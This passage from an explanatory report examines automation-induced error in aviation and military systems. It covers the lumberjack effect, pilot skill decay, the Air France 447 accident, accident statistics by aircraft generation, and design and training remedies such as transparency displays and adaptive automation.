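| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Christopher Wickens, one of Onnasch's co-authors, and his colleagues call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder.

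The benefit in routine work is the best-supported result. The evidence on awareness is weaker, since five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. One exception was Endsley and David Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), in which awareness and workload both tended to rise with the degree of automation. The overall fall in workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Because the method uses ranks, it cannot show whether a takeover became one second or one minute slower.

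Performance after a failure appeared to decline more steeply when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation, because people remember things better when they produce them themselves. An officer deciding how to respond to an unknown aircraft must think about its height, speed and course, but could approve a recommended response without doing so.

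The location of this boundary is less certain than the correlation suggests. Six experiments compared conditions on both sides of it, but the results listed in the meta-analysis imply that only two measured performance after a failure. Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, another co-author of the meta-analysis, helped run both.

Onnasch and colleagues also doubt that a medium degree of automation avoids the trade-off, because each increase seems to bring some extra risk. Whether an increase is worthwhile depends partly on how often the automation fails. If automating a choice saves two seconds each time it works and adds 60 seconds each time it fails, it saves time overall if it fails less than once in 31 decisions. But in dangerous tasks, average time is a poor guide, because those 60 seconds may be the last minute before a collision.

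### Whether trained crews show the same trade-off

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of these 18 experiments used participants who weren't students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Three of the four measured awareness, and none found that it changed with the degree of automation. Only one measured performance after a takeover, and it also found no change.

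That experiment was Metzger and Parasuraman's study of air traffic controllers, who did worse when their aid missed a conflict than when they had no aid. The study's score of zero suggests the ranking method can hide effects that would matter in a control room.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the predictions of the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear power crews in a full simulator. The crews followed realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction. Workload and performance after a fault did not change as predicted either.

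In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested a failure of the automation. The fault was a valve that did not close, while the computer system guiding the crews through their procedures kept working. One would expect a working system to help crews deal with a broken valve, or at least to do no harm. A test of the trade-off would have required the system itself to stop or give wrong instructions.

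They also criticised how the study measured awareness. After each scenario, the crews rated which readings had been important, but an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The study had only eight crews in each condition, so it could have missed a real effect. It also did not measure routine performance. The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues thought these reports deserved more weight.

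Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a finding of no effect is still informative. They suspect the effects outside the laboratory are trivially small. In 2024 they proposed a broader definition of automation failure that includes cases where the automation works as designed but receives false data, as on the 737 MAX.

The objection about the valve is sound, so the nuclear study provides little evidence about how well crews take over when automation stops. But evidence that trained crews suffer as students do is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for complex workplaces. The operators' reports are suggestive, though people are often poor judges of how they would behave in a failure.

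Laboratory studies may also understate the problem. Most present several failures in one session, so participants learn to expect them. People detect later failures better than the first one, and a working crew may face only one failure in several years.

### Which flying skills pilots keep

Awareness can fade within minutes, but skill takes months or years to decline. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots in instrument flying, then retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

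Airline pilots still fly, but they supervise automation that performs many of the same tasks. In principle, they could stay in practice by following its work closely. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested whether pilots do this. They put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a simulator and removed different parts of the automation.

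The pilots' handling skills had survived fairly well, although only two of the 16 said they even sometimes practised without the autopilot and other flying aids. During the arrival and approach, they did not make significantly more errors by hand than with the autopilot. During a missed approach, when a pilot abandons the landing and climbs away, they missed 6 percent of their speed targets with all the flying aids off, but 38 percent when they steered by hand with the flight director and autothrottle on. Partial automation was therefore harder to manage than none, as one might expect after the Asiana accident.

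Navigation was much worse. Without the flight management computer, the pilots had to find their way with radio beacons, a method they had all learned but no longer practised. All but one could still tune the equipment and reach the beacon, but the pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, six then flew the wrong heading, and three had descended below the minimum safe height. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such errors.

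Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that would have announced them.

| Fault | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged behind the true height | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned height |
| Heading indicator was wrong | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their assigned heading |
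| All airspeed readings were wrong | 94% | 94% | 94% slowed until the stall warning activated |

Nearly all the pilots remarked each time that something was wrong, but many then failed to compare the faulty instrument with a working one elsewhere in the cockpit. The airspeed fault was harder because no reliable speed reading remained. Half the pilots triggered the stall warning no more than twice before solving the problem, while the others triggered it 4 to 13 times.

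During the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, and 7 percent of the time when flying entirely by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings in the airspeed test (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots lose the skill because they let the computer navigate without following along. The study had only 16 pilots and no record of how well they had navigated earlier in their careers, so it cannot rule out that weaker navigators pay less attention.

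The test was also stricter than a normal flight, because the second pilot was working with the experimenters and did not point out mistakes that a real colleague would have mentioned.

A later study is less reassuring about handling skills. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reported on 126 randomly selected airline pilots who had flown a simulator approach by hand, without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, followed the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Casner's pilots were volunteers, who may have been more confident in their flying than most. Together, the studies suggest that handling skills last longer than navigation and diagnosis, but that pilots who rarely land an aircraft lose some handling skill too.

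### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell into the Atlantic from cruising height, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigator, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The captain had left for a rest break about eight minutes before the trouble began, leaving two co-pilots at the controls.

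Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to "alternate law". In this mode, an A330 no longer prevents its pilots from raising the nose far enough to stall. In a stall, the air meets the wings at too steep an angle for them to provide enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

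| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. The pilot flying takes over and pulls the nose up. |
| 2:10:08 | The autothrust disconnects. The speed on the left display falls from 274 knots to 156, and a second later to 52. |
| 2:10:10 | The stall warning sounds briefly. |
| Next 40 seconds | The aircraft climbs at up to 7,000 feet a minute. The pilot flying makes some nose-down inputs, and the climb slows to 700 feet a minute near 37,500 feet. |
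| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and sounds continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot selects full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up. |
| About 2:11:06 | The standby speed display recovers and agrees with the left display. |
| Soon after | The aircraft reaches its highest point, about 38,000 feet, and begins to fall. |
| About 2:11:40 | The captain returns. Within seconds, the speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops. |
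| 2:12:02 | The pilot flying says that he has no more displays. |
| About 2:12:17 | He lowers the nose. The speed readings return, and so does the stall warning. |
| 2:13:32 | The aircraft is approaching 10,000 feet. |
| 2:14:28 | The recording ends, with the nose still 16 degrees up and the aircraft falling at nearly 11,000 feet a minute. |

The co-pilots noticed the disconnection at once and soon realised that they had lost the speed readings. The procedure for unreliable airspeed essentially tells pilots to hold a suitable nose angle and thrust until they can sort out the readings, but the BEA found that the crew never connected the problem with this procedure. The pilot flying did too little to correct the aircraft's departure from its flight path, the other pilot was late to recognise it, and the crew never identified the stall.

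They had 46 seconds between the disconnection and the long stall warning. The speed displays disagreed for slightly less than a minute, so the original fault had largely cleared more than three minutes before the crash. But by then the pilot's inputs had created a new and much more serious problem.

The stall warning made that problem harder to understand. The warning depended on the measured angle of the airflow, and the BEA's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447* explains that the aircraft's computers treated that angle as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots. The warning therefore stopped once the aircraft was falling steeply with little forward speed, although the stall had become worse. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose above 60 knots and the warning came back. A crew that did not know this rule could have thought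 that lowering the nose caused the stall.

Air France and the pilots' union SNPL argued that the alarm would have confused the crew. A source at Airbus told FlightGlobal that "the situation was not ambiguous and the stall was obvious", and pointed to the 54 seconds of continuous warning. Airbus has the better argument about those 54 seconds, since the warning was not yet misleading and the pilot was still pulling the nose up. The rule may have helped prevent the crew from recovering afterwards, but by then the angle of attack had passed 40 degrees and they would have had to keep the nose down for some time.

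The BEA offered several possible reasons why two qualified pilots did not respond to the long warning, even though it announced the problem by name. The brief warning at the start may have seemed false. Shaking from the stall can resemble the shaking of an aircraft flying too fast. The flight director, which kept disappearing and returning, may have displayed guidance that made the nose-up inputs seem correct. The recordings cannot confirm any of these reasons.

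In Casner's airspeed test, which is only partly comparable, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose when the stall warning first activated, so pilots who are used to automation can respond correctly. But they were in a simulator, where they could expect something to go wrong, and the 747 warns of a stall by shaking the control column. The Air France pilots were over the ocean at night, and they had to pick out an audible warning from everything else they were hearing.

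For manual flying at 35,000 feet, the co-pilots seem to have been operators who never acquired the skill, as Bainbridge worried would happen, rather than ones who had lost it. According to the BEA, neither had received training at high altitude in manual handling or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Aircraft respond more sensitively to the controls in thin air, and airliners normally cruise on autopilot, so the pilots had had little chance to learn to fly by hand at that height on ordinary flights.

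## Whether automation causes more accidents than it prevents

The Airbus A330 that crashed as Flight 447 belonged to the group of airliners with the lowest fatal accident rate so far. Its crash shows how automation can contribute to a crew's errors, but a list of such crashes cannot show whether crews with less automation would have crashed less often. Answering that question requires comparing more and less automated aircraft. Airliners provide the best data for this comparison because they make tens of millions of flights a year and investigators examine nearly every serious accident.

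### Accident rates by aircraft generation

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jet airliners into four generations by cockpit technology. The accident rates are ten-year averages, and the series for each generation ends when that generation makes fewer than a million flights a year.

| Generation | In service from | What it added | Fatal accidents per million flights |
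|---|---|---|---|
| First, such as the Boeing 707 | 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 (about 1981) |
| Second, such as the Boeing 727 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and autothrottles | 1.11 (about 2008) |
| Third, such as the Boeing 757 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers and terrain warnings | 0.14 (2025) |
| Fourth, such as the Airbus A320 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls with envelope protection | 0.04 (2025) |

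In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. With envelope protection, the computers also keep the aircraft within safe limits. Flight 447 lost one such protection, which guarded against stalling.

The fall from 2.45 to 0.04 exaggerates the effect of automation, because the rates come from different times. The first generation's last figure is about 45 years old, and flying has since become safer for reasons unrelated to cockpit equipment. Only the third and fourth generations have figures for 2025, when the third generation's rate was more than three times the fourth's.

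Even this comparison has weaknesses, and Airbus has an interest in the result, since its aircraft make 79 percent of fourth-generation flights. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved third-generation aircraft. A regional jet collided with an Army helicopter, a cargo Boeing 747 veered off a runway and killed two people in a vehicle, and a cargo MD-11 crashed during take-off after an engine separated from its wing, which fly-by-wire would not have prevented. The two cargo aircraft were 32 and 34 years old. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) notes that older aircraft often carry cargo, so the generations differ in age and type of work as well as in automation.

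Airbus also places the 737 MAX in the third generation, so the two crashes in which software pushed the nose down count against the older group, although they are among the clearest cases of automation causing an accident. Moving them to the fourth generation would narrow the gap between the two generations but not close it.

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) allows a closer comparison between two aircraft families of similar size that do similar work. Over their whole time in service, the third-generation 737-600 to 737-900 have had 0.08 fatal hull losses per million departures, and the original A320 family, which has envelope protection, has had 0.07. (A hull loss is an accident that destroys the aircraft or damages it beyond economic repair.) The A320 entered service about a decade earlier, when flying was more dangerous, and this may hide some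 of its advantage. But the similar rates suggest that fly-by-wire accounts for much less of the difference between generations than the Airbus averages imply.

Airbus and Boeing also disagree about how much authority such software should have. Xu (2021), in *User Centered Design (VII)*, explains that Airbus software prevents the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees or pitching beyond 30, while Boeing lets the pilot exceed the limits in an emergency. Both have so few accidents that Xu considers the data insufficient to judge which design is safer.

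### Warnings about terrain and other aircraft

The evidence is stronger for automation that targets one kind of accident, controlled flight into terrain. In these accidents, a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground or water, usually without realising how close it is. Older warning systems measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below it, so they gave little notice of a steep mountain ahead. Newer ones also compare the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map, so they can warn the crew earlier.

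According to Airbus, the share of flights by aircraft with terrain warnings and flight management computers rose from 68 to 99 percent over the last 20 years, while the rate of fatal accidents of this kind fell by 94 percent. The share of flights without the equipment therefore fell from 32 to 1 percent, a drop of 97 percent. The two declines would be about this close if nearly all the accidents happened to aircraft without it. The comparison is rough because the accident rate is a ten-year average, and unequipped aircraft may also have flown to more dangerous airports. But a general improvement in safety would not by itself explain why these accidents declined faster than fatal losses of control, which fell by 72 percent.

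Similar evidence gives some support to envelope protection. Over their whole history, fourth-generation aircraft have had a 91 percent lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents than third-generation aircraft, and they have had no such accidents in the last ten years.

The benefit of collision warnings is harder to measure. The traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, predicts which will come too close, and instructs the pilots to climb or descend. When both aircraft have it, the systems coordinate so that the crews receive opposite instructions. Boeing lists 36 accidents to commercial jets in 2025, and in two of them someone was seriously injured while an aircraft was responding to a TCAS instruction. Collisions that TCAS prevented cannot appear in a list of accidents, so the list alone can show only the system's harm.

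Prevented accidents are easier to identify with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on American F-16 fighters. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and warns the pilot when a collision is imminent. The system takes control only if the pilot does not respond, perhaps because of distraction, overload or loss of consciousness. It then steers away from the ground and hands the aircraft back. An activation is therefore better evidence of a prevented accident than a warning is. The US Air Force has credited Auto-GCAS with saving several pilots. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, says it has reduced the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots. The company began adding it to the F-35 in 2019.

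Terrain warnings, TCAS and Auto-GCAS monitor the flight while a person flies. Bainbridge criticised the opposite arrangement, in which a person has to monitor the machine, and people's attention to such a task fades after half an hour. The best evidence that automation saves lives therefore comes from systems that do not depend on an operator's vigilance. It is much less informative about systems that people have to supervise, such as an autopilot or software that proposes targets. An automatic safeguard can still be unsafe. The 737 MAX software was meant to protect the aircraft, but it acted on data from a single faulty sensor.

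### What else made flying safer

Airbus itself attributes much of the improvement to regulation, training and safety culture. In the 1980s, it became standard practice to train pilots in crew resource management, which teaches them to share tasks, speak up and question one another, including the captain. From the 1990s, airlines paid more attention to organisational causes of accidents, and they later adopted formal systems for finding hazards before they cause harm. These changes came in during the same decades as the third and fourth generations of aircraft, so overall accident rates do not show how much of the improvement came from each.

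Accident rates seem to depend partly on who operates the aircraft. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports 1.32 accidents per million flights for all airlines in 2025, but 0.72 for its own members. The averages for 2021 to 2025 are 1.27 and 0.80. Members and non-members fly many of the same aircraft types, so maintenance, training and management probably explain part of the difference, though members' aircraft may also be newer on average.

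Automation does not always visibly reduce accidents right away. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, observed that accident rates had improved little in the previous 15 years, although airliners had gained better terrain and collision warnings. This was reason to doubt that more equipment would help. But Boeing reports that the fatal accident rate fell by 60 percent between the decade ending in 2015 and the decade ending in 2025. New equipment takes many years to spread through the world's fleet, which could explain the delay, but so could later improvements in training.

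If automation has caused more airliner accidents than it prevented, other changes must have reduced the accident rate by more than it actually fell, with automation offsetting part of that reduction. This is possible in principle but hard to reconcile with the figures on terrain accidents. The stronger version of the error claim, that the new errors outweigh those automation removes, is therefore probably false for airliners. How much of the improvement is due to automation remains unknown.

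### Accidents that automation helped to cause

There is good evidence from the same industry for the more modest claim that automation brings new kinds of error. Olson reports that as automation took over direct control of aircraft, pilots made fewer wrong control inputs but more often failed to act when they needed to. This is the pattern one would expect from the monitoring experiments.

The 737 MAX also shows that new automation can make a particular aircraft more dangerous. In the Boeing figures, it has had 0.27 fatal hull losses per million departures, more than three times the rate of the 737 models before it. That rate comes from only two accidents in about 7.4 million departures. The expected number at the earlier models' rate is 0.6, so two could have happened by chance. Investigators found that the software moved the stabiliser in both crashes, which is stronger evidence than the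 accident rate.

*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) is a much broader review. An FAA advisory committee and a joint government-industry safety team set up the working group. Its members came from Airbus, Boeing, airlines, a pilots' union and the FAA, and included Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who had studied mode errors since the early 1990s. According to NBAA (2014), an association of business aircraft operators, the group used worldwide data from accidents, incidents and normal operations, and interviews with manufacturers, airlines and training organisations.

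The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group made 29 findings and 18 recommendations in its report, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*. The problems it analysed included selecting the wrong mode, programming the flight management computer incorrectly, handling the aircraft poorly by hand, and failing to check another pilot's entries. According to a summary of the report, its underlying themes included complexity and concern about declining pilot knowledge and skill. Yet the group also credited autopilots, autothrottles and flight management computers with contributing significantly to aviation's safety record. The report, written in part by researchers best known for documenting the faults of cockpit automation, thus considers automation a net benefit to safety, or at least comes close to doing so.

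*The automation explosion* (Pollitt, 2021) reports that errors in operating and monitoring automated systems contributed to over 30 percent of the incidents that the group reviewed. The group found these incidents by searching for keywords in a database of voluntary reports from pilots and others. The percentage therefore depends on which keywords the group chose and on what people decided to report, so it is not an estimate for all incidents.

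Even an accurate percentage of accidents caused by automation could not show whether automation does more harm than good. Suppose an airline industry has 100 accidents a year, and automation then prevents 90 of them but causes five new ones. The industry now has 15 accidents a year, a third of them caused by automation, although automation has reduced the total by 85 percent. As automation removes other causes of accidents, its share can rise while flying becomes much safer.

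*What is going on?* (Read, O’Brien and colleagues, 2020), a smaller study, shows better how the causes combine. It analysed 16 investigation reports on incidents and accidents involving automated systems. According to Xu, the reports came from American, Canadian and Australian databases and covered January 1997 to June 2018. The study used AcciMap, a method that places contributing factors on a diagram with levels from regulators and companies down to crews and equipment, and links each factor to those it influenced.

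Read and colleagues found that several interacting factors contributed to these events. The most common factors concerned situation awareness, compliance with procedures and unsafe acts, judgement and decision-making, the design of the automation, and the organisation's policies for using it. This fits the earlier cases, in which a crew's mistake, a confusing design and poor training usually occurred together. But the sample includes only events in which automation was involved and something went wrong. It can show what such events have in common, but not how often they happen or how many accidents the same systems prevented.

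The safety record of helicopters is less favourable to automation than that of airliners. In 2009 Pollitt flew search-and-rescue missions for the Royal Navy in a Sea King helicopter with no satellite navigation, collision warnings or terrain warnings. By 2019 he was flying an AW139 with far more automation. He compiled the accidents and serious incidents involving commercial helicopters from European Union Aviation Safety Agency member states over the same period, and the trend line rose slightly. Air ambulances averaged 4.2 such events a year, but had 12 in 2018 and seven in 2019.

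These are yearly counts, which cannot be turned into accident rates without the number of flight hours. If the number of accidents had stayed level while flying increased by 30 percent, the accident rate would have fallen by 23 percent. Twelve events in a year are also more than chance would normally produce when the average is 4.2, so something probably changed in 2018, possibly the amount of flying, the standard of reporting or the level of safety.

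Pollitt's examples suggest that better equipment might also fail to reduce accidents because operators take on harder missions. Night-vision goggles and infrared cameras let crews search in darkness and bad weather, so operators may accept missions they would once have refused. The law of stretched systems predicts that they will use some of the added safety in this way. The helicopter figures are therefore a reason not to assume that the airline record applies everywhere, but they do not show that automation made helicopters more dangerous.

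### How better automation can let more errors through

An improvement in each decision can coexist with an increase in total harm. A simple calculation shows how:

undetected failures = number of decisions × machine's failure rate × chance that the operator misses a failure

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. They are based on the assumption that operators check a more reliable machine less carefully, as the experiments on complacency suggest.

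| Situation | Decisions | Machine's failure rate | Failures the operator catches | Undetected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older machine | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 80% | 2 |
| Better machine, same workload | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 0.7 |
| Better machine, ten times the workload | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 7 |

With the same workload, the better machine reduces undetected failures by 65 percent, even though the operator has become much worse at catching them. An operator who caught nothing would still miss only one failure per 1,000 decisions, half as many as before, so in this example complacency reduces the benefit of automation but cannot cancel it.

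A larger workload can leave the organisation with more undetected failures than it had with the older machine. This happens once it makes more than about 2.9 times as many decisions. At ten times the workload, the new machine fails ten times, as the older one did, but the failures are spread among 10,000 decisions instead of 1,000, and the operator catches three of them instead of eight.

Whether the rate or the total matters more depends on who bears the risk. An airline passenger cares mostly about the risk per flight, while a family living near possible targets cares about the number of mistaken attacks. A lower error rate per target does not protect that family if the number of targets grows faster than the error rate falls. In civil aviation, the accident rate has fallen faster than the number of flights has grown. Airbus counts 11.2 million flights in 1985 and 35.2 million in 2025,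 yet the number of accidents has fallen from decade to decade.

The calculation leaves out operators' own errors, such as selecting the wrong mode or overriding a correct recommendation. It also treats every failure as equally serious and ignores the value of the extra decisions. An air defence system that makes ten times as many correct interceptions may save more people than its additional mistakes kill.

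### Why a full count is not available

A complete comparison would need to count the accidents that did not happen. Investigators usually begin work after something has gone wrong, so they rarely study cases in which a terrain warning made a crew climb in time or pilots noticed a wrong mode and corrected it. *Safety and Automation in Aviation*, a set of slides, states that pilots and controllers regularly reduce risk, so the missing cases include successes by people as well as by automation.

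Near misses can fill part of this gap. *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses* (Thoroman, Salmon and Goode, 2020) examined reports of serious near misses for the factors that protected the aircraft as well as those that endangered it. Such reports can show what prevented an accident, but only in cases that someone noticed and reported.

Investigators also have to choose which causes to name. Olson cites an estimate that 65 to 85 percent of accidents are due to human error, and adds that many of these errors involve poor interaction with automated systems. The same accident can thus support a claim about unreliable pilots or unreliable automation. Studies that classify factors in official reports, such as Read and colleagues', depend on the investigators' choices.

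Accident statistics can omit a crash whose cause is not yet known. In June 2025 a Boeing 787 crashed soon after take-off from Ahmedabad, India, killing 260 people. Boeing and Airbus both leave it out of their accident counts because its cause was still undetermined when they published. Including it would raise the fatal accident rate for fourth-generation aircraft, which include the 787, but that rate would still be well below the third generation's.

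Military decision-support systems have almost no comparable public statistics, though the Patriot's record in Iraq is a rare exception. Olson wrote for the Air Force's transport command but relied on studies of civil aircraft. That was reasonable because large transports resemble airliners, but airline data cannot show how often an officer accepts a wrong target.

Maven has helped its users process many more targets. To apply the calculation above to it, outsiders would need to know how many of its recommendations were wrong and how many of the wrong ones its users rejected. The Pentagon has not published these figures.

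## Design, training and rules against automation-induced error

Each remedy for automation-induced error addresses only some mistakes. A signal that a pilot could feel when the autothrottle changed mode might have prevented the Asiana crash, but that kind of remedy would not have helped planners notice that their record of the school in Minab was out of date. Researchers have tested many design changes in simulators. Rules are much harder to test, although armed forces depend on them for the most dangerous uses of automation.

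### Automating information more than decisions

When automation fails, operators' performance seems to fall most if the machine had been choosing the action. A cautious designer therefore automates much of the gathering and arranging of information but little of the choice of action. This mainly guards against errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, because an operator who has to work out the response may notice that the facts do not fit.

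In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared two kinds of cockpit display with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display showing what to do about it. Pilots with either display did better than those with no aid when the display was accurate and worse when it was wrong, and the drop in performance was particularly large with the command display.

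In a 2007 experiment by Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman, eighteen people did a task closer to military work: they matched targets with the units that should attack them. Software helped them by either organising the information or recommending decisions. When the software was more reliable, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrongly organised information did. When it was less reliable, both kinds of error reduced accuracy. Automating only the information therefore has an advantage only if the information is mostly right.

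The protection that human approval gives against an error in the analysis also depends on the operator having time to question the information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to approve the shot, but this gave little protection because the software had already labelled the aircraft a missile and the crew had about a minute to decide.

Some tasks leave no time for a person to decide. Schaffner argues that full automation works best when the sensor does not have to respond to unfolding events and a few measurements can answer a question that engineers could define beforehand, as with a radar tracking an incoming missile. Drone surveillance meets neither condition, because the analyst often learns what to look for only while watching. Software has become much better at recognising objects in video since Schaffner wrote in 2016, but recognising a vehicle still does not show why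 it is there.

### Showing modes, age, sources and uncertainty

Both main displays in the Asiana cockpit showed the word "HOLD", so displaying a mode is not always enough to prevent a mode error. In 1999 Aaron Sklar and Sarter gave pilots in a simulator a vibration at the wrist when the automation changed mode without a command. The pilots noticed more changes and responded faster than with a visual signal alone, and their other visual tasks did not suffer. A vibration does not explain the change, so it would have helped the Asiana trainee only if he had then read the display and known what hold mode did. Operators would also learn to ignore it if it went off for every trivial change.

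Designers can sometimes remove the feature that leads operators into error. After the USS John S. McCain collision, the US Navy decided to replace the touch-screen throttles on its destroyers with physical levers, whose positions a sailor can see and feel. Boeing changed the 737 MAX software to compare both angle-of-attack sensors, to act only once for each high reading, and never to push harder than the pilots can counteract with the control column. These changes do not rely on anyone's attention, but engineers can make them only for faults they know about.

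To guard against old data, a targeting screen could show when someone last verified each target's classification, the source of that classification and the date of the newest image. Because a date would be easy to overlook on a list of 1,000 targets, the software could also refuse to accept a target whose last check was too old, which would force someone to look. Neither measure would help if the person who looked at a recent image failed to recognise a school. And if half the database were out of date, commanders under pressure would probably find a way around the refusal.

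An automated aid's uncertainty is worth showing when it varies from case to case. In 2006 John McGuirl and Sarter gave 30 flight instructors in a simulator an aid for handling icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw its confidence level as it changed. Those who saw the confidence level had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a first response that was not working.

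Such a display works only if the confidence is calibrated, which means that about 90 percent of the judgements marked "90 percent" are right. Software with mistaken criteria can assign high confidence to a wrong judgement. The Tornado fitted the Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile, so a confidence score based on that definition could have been high.

### Displays that give the machine's reasons

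An operator who sees only a recommendation can either accept it or work the problem out from scratch. If the display also gives the reasons for the recommendation, the operator can check them for errors. Human factors researchers call showing these reasons transparency.

Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested agent transparency in 2016 with people who directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a best plan and a second choice. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The lowest level showed only the basic plan. The next added the agent's reasoning, and the highest also added its predictions of the outcome and the uncertainty of those predictions.

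The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information such as the commander's intentions, so someone who always accepted it would have been right 62.5 percent of the time. Participants made better decisions as transparency increased, and they took no longer and reported no higher workload. Earlier studies had found that extra explanation increased time and effort, so the lack of an increase here may be due to this particular display.

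People in the trial also had good reason to check the aid, because it was wrong in three cases out of eight. Users soon learn to be careful with an aid that errs that often, but not with one that is wrong once in a thousand cases.

Explanations can make automation bias worse. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Mercado's results may have differed because the participants had separate information about the mission to compare with the agent's reasons. Without such information, a persuasive explanation gives people no independent check on the answer, because both come from the same system.

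Designers can also make operators think before they see the advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this on 199 people, using designs that made them decide first, wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people least liked the designs that helped them most. The designs also take time, and an officer with 72 seconds for each target, the pace army leaders hoped for with Maven, could form only a hasty first opinion.

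### Adaptive automation

Adaptive automation adjusts how much the machine does as conditions change. It can take over tasks when the operator is overloaded and give them back during quiet periods to keep the operator involved. The trigger may be the number of tasks waiting, a fall in performance, or a physical sign of workload such as brain activity.

Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested the second use in 1996, with much the same simulated flying tasks as in Parasuraman's experiment on complacency. Automation monitored the engines during three 30-minute sessions while people did the other tasks. All groups detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. One group then had to monitor the engines manually for ten minutes. In a second group, only participants who had been monitoring poorly had to do so. The remaining participants never did.

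After the automation resumed, both groups that used adaptive automation detected significantly more of its failures than before. Ten minutes of manual work, about 11 percent of the total time, was enough to improve monitoring. The experiment ended 40 minutes later, so it does not show how often an operator on an eight-hour shift would need a period of manual work.

In 2009 Parasuraman, Keryl Cosenzo and Ewart de Visser tested the first use with people supervising several air and ground vehicles. Target-recognition software switched on only when a participant began to miss changes on the map. Participants noticed more changes and reported a lower workload than when the software ran all the time, and both arrangements were better than working by hand.

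The weakness is that the system changes mode without a command, a kind of change that the airline pilots Sarter studied often missed. Worse, it does so when the operator is overloaded and least likely to notice. An operator who does not realise that the software has stopped identifying targets may take an empty list to mean that there are no targets.

A poorly chosen trigger could also make the system repeatedly turn help on and off. Suppose help starts when an analyst's utilisation passes 70 percent, and lowers it to 50 percent. If help stops as soon as utilisation is below 70 percent, the full load returns at once and help starts again. To avoid this, the software would have to estimate what the load would be without help, and withdraw help only when that estimate was comfortably low.

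Hawley and colleagues describe the Patriot's switch from semi-automatic to automatic mode as "trading" control, and say the main difficulty is deciding when to hand control over and when to take it back. Letting the operator decide avoids surprises but gives a busy person one more decision to make, so it can become a form of clumsy automation. A sensible compromise is for the operator to set the conditions for switching in advance and for the system to announce every change, although the operator may still miss the announcement.

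### Training for failures and flying by hand

Skitka's students followed fewer wrong instructions after being told about the errors automation can cause, but they still missed events that the aid did not report. Experiencing a failure may work better than hearing about one. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid make mistakes during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely.

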